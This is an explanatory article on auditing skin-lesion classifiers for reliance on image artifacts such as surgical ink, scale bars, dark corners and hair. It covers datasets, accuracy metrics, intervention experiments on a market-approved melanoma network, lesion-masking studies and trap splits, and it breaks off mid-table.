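# Auditing skin-lesion classifiers for reliance on ink markings, rulers, hair, image borders and skin tone

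## Skin-lesion images, their artifacts, and what an audit has to show

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that uses a photograph to score how likely a mark on the skin is to be cancer. Developers train its neural network on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, and the network learns whatever pixel patterns go with each diagnosis. These can include patterns outside the lesion, such as a ruler at the edge of the picture or a line of purple ink, if they appear more often beside cancers than beside harmless moles. The classifier may then perform well on test photographs from the same clinics and worse on photographs from anywhere else. An audit is a procedure for determining which image features a trained classifier's output depends on.

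### Melanoma, its lookalikes, and two kinds of photograph

Most audits concern melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia et al., 2024) attributes 75% of deaths from skin tumours to it. Several harmless growths resemble melanoma: ordinary moles (nevi), seborrheic keratoses (waxy, wart-like growths) and dermatofibromas (small, firm nodules). *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai et al.) audited five classifiers by testing how well they told melanoma from these lookalikes, although some of the developers had designed theirs to separate all malignant lesions from all benign ones.

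Skin-lesion photographs are either dermoscopic or clinical. A dermoscopic image is a magnified photograph taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld lens that cuts out reflection from the skin's surface and so shows the structures underneath. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph, with less detail of the pigment but a view of where on the body the lesion sits and what surrounds it. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the unwanted content in dermoscopic images is typically ruler marks and dark corners, while in clinical images it is typically skin markings and clothing.

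The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers do best on the kind of image they were trained on. Of the five classifiers in that audit, the one trained only on clinical images did worst on dermoscopic images, but one trained on no clinical images did best on the clinical set. Some of the classifiers had probably been trained on some of the test images, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### The datasets

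The audits draw on a small group of image collections. The largest is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has also run yearly classification challenges since 2016. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, all but 893 of them moles or melanomas, according to *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018). Kurtansky's *From Principles to Practice* gives a later total of 549,575 public images, of which only somewhat over 120,000 are dermoscopic according to *IMA++* (2025). Much of the rest comes from a single addition of 400,000 small crops from three-dimensional body photographs, described in *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024). Classifiers "trained on ISIC" in the audit literature were mostly trained on the archive's older, dermoscopic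 images.

Two collections make up much of that part. HAM10000 combines images from the Medical University of Vienna, a referral centre whose patients often have many moles, with images from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, where patients have heavy sun damage. BCN20000 comes from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona and deliberately includes difficult cases, such as lesions on nails or too big for the dermatoscope's opening.

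Two smaller datasets are useful for their labels. PH2 has detailed notes on each image. Derm7pt, available from SFU's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, has labels for the seven-point checklist, which doctors use to score a lesion for named warning signs.

The usual choices for clinical images are Fitzpatrick17k and Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), whose labels differ greatly in reliability. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, assembled Fitzpatrick17k from two online atlases and had annotators label each picture with a Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to sun. They do not know whether biopsies confirmed the atlases' diagnoses. A dermatologist who checked 504 of the pictures judged 3.4% wrongly labelled. The dataset also contains near-duplicates, which *When Annotation Patterns Are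 Learned* (2026) removes, keeping only 11,394 images.

DDI is far smaller and far cleaner. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues introduced it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). They collected the images from Stanford clinics, where staff photograph every lesion before biopsy, so a pathologist's report supports each label. They matched patients with the darkest and the lightest skin types by diagnosis, age and sex.

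| Dataset | Kind | Images | Contents and origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | dermoscopic | 200 | 160 moles, 40 melanomas | Tschandl and colleagues |
| Derm7pt | both | over 2,000 | labels for the seven-point checklist | SFU |
| HAM10000 | dermoscopic | 10,015 | seven diagnostic classes; Vienna and Queensland | Tschandl and colleagues |
| BCN20000 | dermoscopic | 18,946 | eight classes, and an "unknown" class for testing; Barcelona | Hernández-Pérez and colleagues |
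| ISIC 2019 | dermoscopic | 25,331 for training | HAM10000, BCN20000 and images from New York | ISIC |
| ISIC 2020 | dermoscopic | 33,126 for training | six centres, including Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland | ISIC |
| Fitzpatrick17k | clinical | 16,577 | 114 skin conditions; two online atlases | Groh and colleagues |
| DDI | clinical | 656 | biopsied lesions only; Stanford | Daneshjou and colleagues |

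### How artifacts get into the pictures

An artifact is anything in the image that is not the lesion or a medical sign of disease. Many artifacts come from something a doctor did before taking the picture, often after forming a view of the lesion.

Ink is the clearest case. Doctors mark lesions with a surgical pen before a biopsy, and they biopsy the lesions they find suspicious, so ink is correlated, imperfectly, with melanoma. Rulers are correlated with melanoma for a similar reason, because doctors place them beside suspicious lesions to record their size but seldom do so for moles that don't worry them. Coloured stickers are instead associated with benign lesions. They appear in a series of photographs of children's moles, which are nearly always benign, so a classifier could learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign.

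Dark corners come from the equipment, not from a clinician's judgment. The dermatoscope has a round opening and the photograph is rectangular, so some devices leave the corners black. About 20% of the BCN20000 images have a dark frame of this kind. Dark corners can still correlate with diagnosis, because both devices and patients differ between hospitals. A referral centre for high-risk melanoma contributes more melanomas to the archive than a general clinic does, and they all carry the artifacts of its own equipment.

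Colour can also reveal an image's source. Vienna's oldest images are scans of film slides, and Tschandl and colleagues adjusted images by hand only where they were too dark or had a visible yellow or green tinge. Some dermatoscopes need a fluid such as gel between lens and skin, and the HAM10000 team removed pictures in which gel bubbles hid the lesion. They also removed pictures with tattoos or jewellery for privacy, but deliberately kept those with hair because doctors see it in practice. Cleaning a dataset therefore determines which artifacts a classifier can learn. Fitzpatrick17k was cleaned much less, and *CIRCLe* (2022) notes uneven lighting, odd backgrounds and even watermarks in its images.

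Skin tone is a property of the patient, but it can also predict the label. In Fitzpatrick17k, the average skin type ranges from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaly rash. This difference may come from who gets each disease, whose pictures the atlases collected, or both.

Researchers have since counted artifacts by hand, and some newer datasets come with artifact annotations. MILK10k, a recent ISIC dataset with a dermoscopic and a clinical image of each of 5,240 lesions, has annotations that include hair, gel and pen markings.

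### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a classifier scores nine lesions between 0 and 1. The four melanomas get 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.45. The five moles get 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier labels a lesion malignant if its score is above a chosen threshold, here 0.55.

- Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags. It flags three of the four melanomas, so 75%.
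- Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears. It clears four of the five moles, so 80%.
- AUC is the probability that it scores a random malignant image above a random benign one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a melanoma and a mole, and the melanoma has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Chance would give 0.5.

Lowering the threshold to 0.43 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 60%. The AUC doesn't change, because the scores are the same. When Daneshjou and colleagues tested a classifier trained on HAM10000 on the DDI images, they kept the threshold that had suited its original test data. It classified most lesions as benign, even though its AUC was the best of the three classifiers they tested.

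Plain accuracy can be nearly worthless here because malignant images are rare. *Double-Condensing Attention Condenser* counts 584 among the 33,126 images in the ISIC 2020 training set, so a classifier that always answers "benign" would be right on 98.2% of them. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which with two classes is the average of sensitivity and specificity (77.5% for the nine lesions at the first threshold).

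Anriot and colleagues used both kinds of measure in a June 2026 *JAMA Dermatology* study, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, which compared three models with 652 physicians on a pool of 1,117 everyday cases. Experts with more than ten years' experience named the right diagnosis 74.2% of the time, against 72.2% for the best model, PanDerm, and 56.7% for an older neural network. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports that PanDerm led on the simpler question of benign or malignant, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against the physicians' 0.65, but that the most experienced readers missed the fewest cancers.

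### Why a correlation is not yet reliance

In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 200 show melanomas and 800 show moles. A ruler appears in 100 of the melanoma pictures and 100 of the mole pictures. The ruler correlates with the diagnosis because half of the pictures with a ruler show a melanoma, compared with one in eight of those without.

Now suppose a classifier ignores rulers and gives every melanoma a score of 0.8 and every mole 0.2. Its average score is 0.5 on pictures with a ruler and 0.275 on pictures without one. Its output also correlates with the ruler, but only because a larger share of the pictures with a ruler show melanomas.

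Now suppose a second classifier does the same but adds 0.1 whenever the image contains a ruler. Its averages are 0.6 and 0.275. Such averages alone aren't enough to tell the two classifiers apart. Erasing the ruler from an image and scoring it again does distinguish them, because the first classifier's score stays the same while the second's drops by 0.1. Comparing melanomas only with other melanomas would also work in this simplified example, but not if doctors tended to measure larger and darker melanomas, which any classifier should score higher.

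An intervention changes one feature of an image and measures how the classifier's output changes. An auditor can do this by photographing a mole before and after inking the skin around it. An audit can report three separate findings: that an artifact correlates with the diagnosis in a dataset, that a model's output correlates with the artifact, and that changing the artifact changes the output. Only the last shows that the model relies on the artifact. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

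Removing an artifact can show that a classifier relies on it only if the removal changes nothing else that affects performance. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues worried that the dark frames in BCN20000 would bias classifiers, so they trained six networks on the images with and without the frames cropped off. Balanced accuracy rose with cropping for all six, but each gain (between 0.005 and 0.017) was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Cropping also makes the lesion larger in the picture, which could help a network that did not rely on the frames, so the result is compatible with a shortcut but does not establish one.

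### Four questions for every audit

Anyone reading an audit of a skin-lesion classifier can put the same questions to it:

1. What did it expose? The answer should name the feature and say which of the three findings the evidence supports.
2. By what method? Some methods start from a suspect, such as ink, and test it. Others search for features that nobody had thought of.
3. How did the researchers confirm it? A heat map or a dermatologist's impression is a lead, which an intervention can then check.
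4. If they tried a correction, did it hold on external data, meaning images from a hospital, camera or collection that supplied none of the training images?

External test data are hard to find because some public datasets share images or source hospitals. ISIC 2019 contains the whole HAM10000 training set, so if a classifier is trained on one and tested on the other, its test set includes training images. ISIC 2020 draws on several of the same hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues used three datasets, and DDI was the only one they knew to be free of overlap with every classifier's training data. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

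A drop in performance on external data does not prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut. The three classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested had reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their original data, but scored only 0.56 to 0.67 on DDI. Excluding uncommon diseases raised the AUCs to between 0.64 and 0.74, so unfamiliar diagnoses explain part of the drop. The rest could come from the phone cameras, from darker skin, from the fact that doctors had found every one of these lesions doubtful enough to biopsy, or from the absence of an artifact the classifiers had relied on. An audit is needed to identify the cause.

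Testing on the original data can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an improved classifier look worse. If ink is associated with melanoma in a hospital's archive, it is also associated with melanoma in that archive's test images. A classifier that no longer relies on ink has lost a useful clue there, so its AUC on those images may well fall. Any benefit can show only on images where ink is unrelated to the diagnosis.

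## Surgical ink and a market-approved melanoma classifier

Between August and November 2018, dermatologists in Heidelberg tested whether marking the skin with gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical skin markers, could change the result from a melanoma classifier already on the market. The classifier was Moleanalyzer pro, a neural network from the German company FotoFinder Systems. It had European approval as a medical device, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. It scores each image from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as malignant.

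### The same 130 lesions in three versions

Winkler and colleagues (2019) used 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Their basic procedure was to photograph a lesion on clean skin, mark the skin and photograph the lesion again. They made a third set of images by cropping the ink out of the pictures by hand.

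| Image set | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The published specificities of 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with it correspond to 90 and 49 of 107 moles. Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, so the classifier flagged as suspected melanomas at least 41 moles that it had cleared on clean skin. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart, at 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

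Ink also made a "malignant" verdict weaker evidence of melanoma. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags divided by the share of moles that it flags, was about 6 on clean skin and about 1.8 with ink. It fell because the classifier flagged more than half of the inked moles, along with every melanoma.

In a clinic, the ink usually goes on after the doctor has decided on a biopsy. A classifier that raises its score when ink is present will therefore tend to agree with that decision, which makes it of little use as a second opinion.

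AUC fell far less than specificity, from 0.969 to 0.922, so AUC alone could make the ink seem nearly harmless. The nine invented lesions used earlier to explain AUC show how specificity can fall while AUC stays the same. Adding 0.06 to all nine scores keeps the lesions in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.85, but a second mole now crosses the threshold of 0.55 and specificity drops from 80% to 60%. The Heidelberg ink had roughly this effect, raising scores overall while the melanomas mostly stayed above the moles.

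The AUC in the table also compares marked moles with marked melanomas. Real collections mix marked and unmarked pictures, which can change the AUC. If the extra 0.06 is added only to the five invented moles, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75. Adding it only to the melanomas raises the AUC and makes the classifier look better than it is.

### What cropping restored

Cropping reduced the false alarms to three, compared with 17 for the same moles on unmarked skin. The confidence interval for specificity on the cropped images, 92.1% to 99.0%, lies wholly above the one for the unmarked images.

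So cropping must have done something besides removing ink. As with the dark frames in BCN20000, it also makes the lesion larger in the picture, and discards most of the surrounding skin. The effect of ink by itself can therefore be measured by comparing marked images with unmarked ones, but not with cropped ones.

Cropping is attractive as a remedy because a clinic can do it without access to the network. However, somebody has to crop each picture by hand, and a mark drawn right at the lesion's edge may be impossible to cut away cleanly. The trial also tested cropping only on the 130 lesions that had exposed the problem, so it did not check whether the gain would appear in a second collection.

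### Why the pairing is strong evidence, and what it leaves open

The Heidelberg images show each lesion with and without ink. The ink was the intended difference between the two pictures, so the higher scores can't come from marked lesions being larger or darker than unmarked ones.

Two photographs of the same mole are never quite identical, even without ink, and these differences can change the classifier's prediction. For a 2026 poster from the same department, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 images of 385 lesions with the same product, varying only the zoom, the rotation and the moment of capture. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of the repeats. At that rate, about eight of 107 moles would change class, some in each direction. The ink produced a net shift of 41 towards "malignant",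 so ordinary variation between shots explains little of it.

Winkler and colleagues also computed attribution maps with a simple gradient method, which estimates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score. The maps linked the false alarms to the blue of the markings. This agrees with the result of the intervention, which is the main evidence.

The experiment does not show why the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that skin markings may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. This is the obvious guess, since doctors often mark suspicious lesions with surgical pens, but confirming it would require counting the markings in the 120,000 training images.

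There is at least one rival explanation. Dermatologists treat blue and blue-white areas inside a lesion as a warning sign, and a network could learn this sign from real melanomas and then apply it to violet dye on healthy skin, even if no training image contained ink. Removing every inked picture from the training data would fix a learned association between ink and melanoma, but it would not fix this problem. Ink is a shortcut in the strict sense only if it predicted melanoma in the training data, and the experiment established that the classifier relied on ink without establishing that.

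The study included only 23 melanomas, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The rise from 95.7% to 100% reflects a single lesion, and the confidence interval for the unmarked images extends down to 79%. All the scores came from one product, so they don't show how often other classifiers share the fault. The team also added some of the markings electronically when they could not get a second photograph of inked skin. This leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but a network may respond somewhat differently to pasted colour than to dye on skin.

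None of this weakens the paper's advice to avoid skin markings in images meant for a classifier. Other researchers have since used the Heidelberg images to test networks trained to ignore ink and rulers, and ink is now used to test large multimodal models too.

### Scale bars

A scale bar is a small ruler in the image. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested Moleanalyzer pro on images with scale bars from different manufacturers. By then the network had been trained on more than 150,000 images. As in the ink experiment, which had the same trial registration, there were 107 moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers digitally added six different bars to each image and kept a version without a bar, which made 910 images.

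Without a bar, the classifier flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Two of the six bars did not significantly lower specificity. The other four were worse than the ink, reducing specificity to between 43.9% (60 false alarms) and 0% (all 107 moles called malignant).

Sensitivity hardly changed, staying between 87.0% and 95.7% whichever bar the picture carried, so the classifier missed at least one melanoma with every bar. With the worst bar, it also flagged every mole. Raising all the scores equally could produce this result only if the missed melanoma already ranked below all of the moles, so the bar must have changed the ranking as well. The AUC figures support this. Two bars lowered AUC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than chance. No change of threshold could make a classifier with an AUC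 of 0.520 useful.

The network responded differently to the six bars, although a doctor would see each of them as a ruler. A clinic could therefore get good results with one camera and useless ones with another while photographing the same patients. One possible reason for the difference is that a manufacturer's bar appears in pictures from the clinics that bought its camera, and some of those clinics see more melanomas. The effect of the intervention is again clear, but its origin in the training data is conjecture.

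The team superimposed the scale bars digitally, so the two images in each pair differed only where the bar lay. They recommended leaving scale bars out of images intended for a classifier unless its developers have taken specific measures against the effect. This is easier when the camera's software draws the bar and can switch it off than when the ruler is etched on the lens plate.

### Dark corners

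Dark corners were the least harmful of the three artifacts. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) started with images of 233 lesions, 60 malignant and 173 benign, photographed without dark corners. They made three edited versions of each image, with small, medium and large dark corners, and submitted all 932 images to Moleanalyzer pro.

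The classifier performed about as well with small and medium corners as with none. With large corners its scores rose, and specificity fell from 96.5% to 87.9% as false positives increased from six to 21. It also detected 58 of the 60 cancers, up from 54, though chance could explain that increase. The AUC was 0.961 without corners and 0.962 with large ones.

This is close to a case where all the scores rise together and the lesions keep their order. A clinic whose dermatoscope always leaves large corners could, in principle, recover its specificity by raising the threshold. That would not work for a clinic with several devices, because a single threshold would be too high for some pictures or too low for others.

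The reliance on dark corners is real but modest, and its cause is as uncertain as with the ink. Referral centres use different equipment, which could have linked dark corners to melanoma in the training images. The network may also have learned to associate large dark areas with melanoma, and so respond to any added darkness. Large corners hide some skin as well. *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, by Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, reports that research networks performed better when synthetic dark corners were added to the training images, so the artifact need not permanently impair performance.

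### Later versions and other makers

The product has changed since 2018. FotoFinder (2024) issued a manual for software version 6.1 in June 2024. The poster by Zimmermann and colleagues describes the network as certified under the European Union's newer medical device rules in class IIa, a lower-to-middle risk category. On their first image of each lesion, the network had a sensitivity of 91.9%, a specificity of 87.8% and an AUC of 0.947.

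The score changed by an average of 0.102 between images of the same lesion, and the verdict changed in about one repeat in 13. The poster describes the network as highly robust but advises doctors to use it only to support their own decisions. It is a useful check on stability, but it included no ink, bars or dark corners, so it does not show whether the newer software still reacts to them.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly repeated the ink experiment on a later version of the classifier, and FotoFinder does not seem to have replied publicly to the 2019 findings. The closest thing to a retest is the 2021 scale-bar experiment, in which a network with a larger training set still reacted to marks outside the lesion.

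Other groups have studied approved classifiers without manipulating artifacts. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* comes from a study in which two commercial networks each scored five successive pictures of each lesion. Its 585 images are public, so anyone can run the same stability test on a new classifier.

Results were much weaker in Australia, where Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested an approved network on lesions suspected of being melanoma at two primary care clinics, in Townsville and on the Gold Coast. Accuracy was 56.6%, and the AUC was 0.602 at one clinic and 0.615 at the other. The positive likelihood ratio was 1.4, lower than the 1.8 for Moleanalyzer pro on inked skin in Heidelberg. The weaker performance can't be attributed to artifacts, because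 lesions that already worry a doctor are hard to tell apart, the patients were different, and nobody changed a feature of the images to test its effect.

Some manufacturers deal with ink by excluding it. SkinVision's *Instructions for Use*, for a smartphone app that assesses photographs of skin spots, exclude spots with foreign matter such as marker, tattoo ink or sunscreen, spots under a significant amount of hair, and, because of camera limitations, spots on skin of Fitzpatrick types IV to VI. A manufacturer may exclude ink simply because it covers the lesion, so the exclusion is not evidence that SkinVision's software has the Heidelberg fault. It does make users responsible for keeping ink out of their photographs. If a user overlooks the instruction, ink may affect the network's assessment of that picture.

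## Hand-labelled artifacts and test sets built to expose them

Moleanalyzer pro's training images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot count how many of the melanoma images show ink markings. Researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil instead used public collections, which let them label the artifacts themselves, train their own networks and choose which images to use for training and testing.

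### Erasing the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, began by hiding the lesion. They used 2,594 dermoscopic images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for doctors and the source of Derm7pt. Both sets contained melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses. They made four versions of every image:

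1. the whole image;
2. the image with the lesion blacked out, which leaves its outline and the skin around it;
3. the image with a black rectangle over the lesion, which hides the outline too;
4. the image with a rectangle of at least 250 × 250 pixels over the lesion, which hides about 70% of a picture 299 pixels square.

For each version, they trained new networks on ten random 70/30 training/test splits of the ISIC images and tested them on images altered in the same way. In a second design, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) later reported the average AUCs in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* alongside results from a new run, in which they replaced everything outside the lesion with the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images.

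| Version | ISIC | ISIC to Atlas | ISIC, averaged background | ISIC to Atlas, averaged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

A network trained on only the rim of each picture scored 0.711 on ISIC, keeping more than half of the whole-image network's lead over chance. A control network trained and tested on entirely black pictures scored 0.5.

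These figures establish that something outside the lesion correlates with the diagnosis in both collections, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. Every network in the experiment learned from altered images that contained no better signal, whereas a network trained on whole images could base its diagnosis on the lesion.

The lead over chance need not come from artifacts. Healthy skin may carry real clues, such as sun damage. The rectangle's position and size are also clues, because it sits wherever the lesion sits and grows when the lesion is too large for 250 pixels. In the run with averaged backgrounds, the pictures with the large rectangle differed in little except its position and size, and the AUC on ISIC was 0.598. Position and size therefore seem to account for roughly half of the lead over chance, and the real background for the rest.

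Bissoto and colleagues also tried adding information, giving networks the whole image plus a fourth channel containing ISIC's maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network. Performance did not improve. Networks that received only the maps did worse than networks that received only the skin around the lesion.

### The comparison with dermatologists

The 2019 result is best known as the claim that a network given images with the lesion hidden outperforms dermatologists. The dermatologists' AUC of 0.67 comes from a separate benchmark, in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 dermoscopic images in an electronic questionnaire. The images were 80 moles and 20 melanomas drawn at random from the ISIC Archive, with the lesions fully visible.

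The comparison is therefore between the networks' 0.71 on images that were mostly erased and the dermatologists' 0.67 on a different set of intact images. The dermatologists did not diagnose the erased images. In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues themselves described the networks as reaching "expert-level performance", a phrase that omits these conditions.

Results depend heavily on the choice of images. On the Atlas, the seven-point checklist scored from the collection's own annotations had an AUC of 0.917, far above any network's score there. Bissoto and colleagues attribute that to the Atlas's purpose, since its editors probably picked good teaching examples. If the human benchmark can vary that much between collections, a four-point lead across two collections means little. The comparison with chance does support their conclusion about the data.

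### Seven artifacts and how easily a network finds them

For the 2020 study, the group labelled all 3,466 images by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, and patches stuck to the patient's skin. They then trained a separate network to detect each artifact and tested it on whole ISIC images, on ISIC images with 90% of the pixels hidden, and on the Atlas, which has no gel borders or patches.

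| Artifact | Detection AUC, ISIC | ISIC, 90% hidden | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| Gel borders | 0.934 | 0.796 | none present |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Rulers | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | none present |

A network can evidently learn to detect any of these artifacts, which it must do to use them as shortcuts, but this doesn't show that it uses them that way. The Atlas column shows how much this learning depends on the dataset. Rulers were among the easiest artifacts to detect in ISIC but the hardest in the Atlas, where they look different.

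Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between the artifact labels and the diagnoses, which was puzzling because the networks had done so well without the lesion. A network might combine several weak clues, but the researchers thought it more likely that the networks relied on features no person would label, such as slight differences between cameras.

A later experiment supports the first idea, at least in principle. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, put a coloured square at the border of every training image from HAM10000. They assigned one colour to melanoma and another to the other class, and varied the share of each class's images that carried its assigned colour from 52%, barely above chance, to 80%. Even between 52% and 60%, performance rose on test images with the same colour scheme and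 fell on images with the colours swapped. When the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, performance stayed stable however biased the training had been.

The researchers controlled the artifact here, so the classifier's dependence on it is not in doubt. However, the squares are more regular than real artifacts. Each one covered about 8% of the picture, and every training image had one.

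### How common the artifacts are, and what they go with

The correlations below run from −1 to 1. A positive number means the artifact is more common in melanomas or other malignant images, and 0 means it is equally common in both groups.

Several teams have counted artifacts in overlapping parts of the ISIC archive, with quite different counts. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) labelled all 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, marking ink and dark corners by hand and using a network, with manual correction, for rulers and hair. They found dark corners in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621.

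*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method for dividing a network's internal variation among named concepts, uses an older set of labels for the same images. That set marks only 260 images as having a ruler, about one-thirteenth as many as Wegley's team found. A separate label for "piano-like" rulers explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all.

*The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) gives hand counts of artifacts by diagnosis for a sample of 2,000 images from ISIC 2019 and 2020, half of them malignant. The correlations in the table's row for that sample follow from those counts. The 2022 row comes from *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, for which Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) trained networks on their 2018 hand labels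 and used the networks to label the larger ISIC 2019. The two values in each cell are for the training and test portions of ISIC 2019.

| Collection | Dark corners | Rulers | Hair | Ink | Patches or plasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, all images | 36.3% of images | 13.6% | not counted | 2.5% | not counted | Wegley and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019, older labels | not labelled | 1.0%; +0.18 | not labelled | not given | 0.7% | Rane and colleagues |
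| ISIC 2019 without carcinomas | +0.12, +0.14 | +0.14, +0.16 | −0.10, −0.11 | +0.02, +0.03 | −0.14, −0.15 | Bissoto and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 and 2020, sample of 2,000 | 25.1% of malignant, 5.7% of benign; +0.27 | 28.7%, 21.1%; +0.09 | dense hair 5.0%, 11.0%; −0.11 | counted under "other" | counted under "other" | Mikołajczyk and colleagues |
| BCN20000 | about 20% of images | not counted | not counted | not counted | not counted | Hernández-Pérez and colleagues |
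| Interactive Atlas | rare | present, different style | present | present | none | Bissoto and colleagues |

HAM10000 has no row because Wegley and colleagues give one total for all of ISIC 2019, which includes it. They also don't break their counts down by diagnosis.

Dark corners correlate with malignancy in every count by diagnosis, but the strength of the correlation varies by a factor of two. Pewton and colleagues found the same pattern in a balanced selection of ISIC images, where 2,062 melanomas and 569 other lesions had dark corners. Rulers also correlate with melanoma each time, at between 0.09 and 0.18. The highest figure comes from the 260 labelled images, so it may describe one type of ruler more than rulers in general. Class balance and the choice of diagnoses also differ from row to row, which by itself changes the size of a correlation.

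Hair is slightly more common in images of benign lesions, and in the hand-counted sample almost all of the difference comes from dense hair. Ordinary hair appeared in 44.4% of malignant images and 46.7% of benign ones. Ink, which caused 41 extra false alarms in Heidelberg, has almost no correlation with melanoma in ISIC 2019. The Heidelberg product had different training data, so this doesn't establish why it responded to ink, but it does show that auditors can't assume ink correlates with melanoma in a public collection.

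Some associations are absent from other datasets. Plasters occur only in pictures of moles in ISIC 2019, according to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), and the Atlas has no patches, so a network that treats them as a sign of a benign lesion would not have that clue there. Rane and colleagues also report that red colour correlates with moles (0.22) and camera reflections with benign keratosis (0.16) in ISIC 2019. Redness is the clearest case of an association that changes sign, which it does between images from Vienna and images from Barcelona. For the artifacts in the table, the published numbers differ in size but keep the same sign.

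An artifact's correlation with malignancy is a poor guide to how it will shift a classifier's predictions. Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained a classifier on real ISIC images and then pasted five different rulers into each of 7,530 test images. On average, 76 predictions switched from malignant to benign and five switched the other way, although rulers are more common in malignant images. This may be because a pasted ruler can cover part of the lesion. The number of switches varied widely between rulers. Pasted frames mostly pushed predictions towards malignant, but thin frames tended to push them towards benign.

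### Trap splits

A trap split divides a dataset so that the correlations between artifacts and diagnoses are stronger in training and reversed in testing. Relying on the artifacts then lowers a model's test score instead of raising it.

Suppose the training set has 500 melanomas and 500 moles, with a ruler in 80% of the melanoma images and 20% of the mole images, and the test set has these proportions reversed. A rule that predicts melanoma whenever a ruler is present is 80% accurate on the training set but 20% accurate on the test set. Suppose another rule uses only the lesion and is 75% accurate on both. Training favours the ruler rule because it is five points more accurate on the training set, and the test set then exposes its reliance on rulers.

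To build a real trap split, the Campinas group run an optimisation over the seven artifact labels. It tries, for example, to send most malignant images with dark corners to the training set and most benign images with dark corners to the test set. The 2022 version adds a bias setting from 0 to 1, which is the chance that an image follows this procedure instead of going to a random side. These are the correlations with melanoma at the two extremes:

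| Artifact | Random split, training | Full trap, training | Full trap, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
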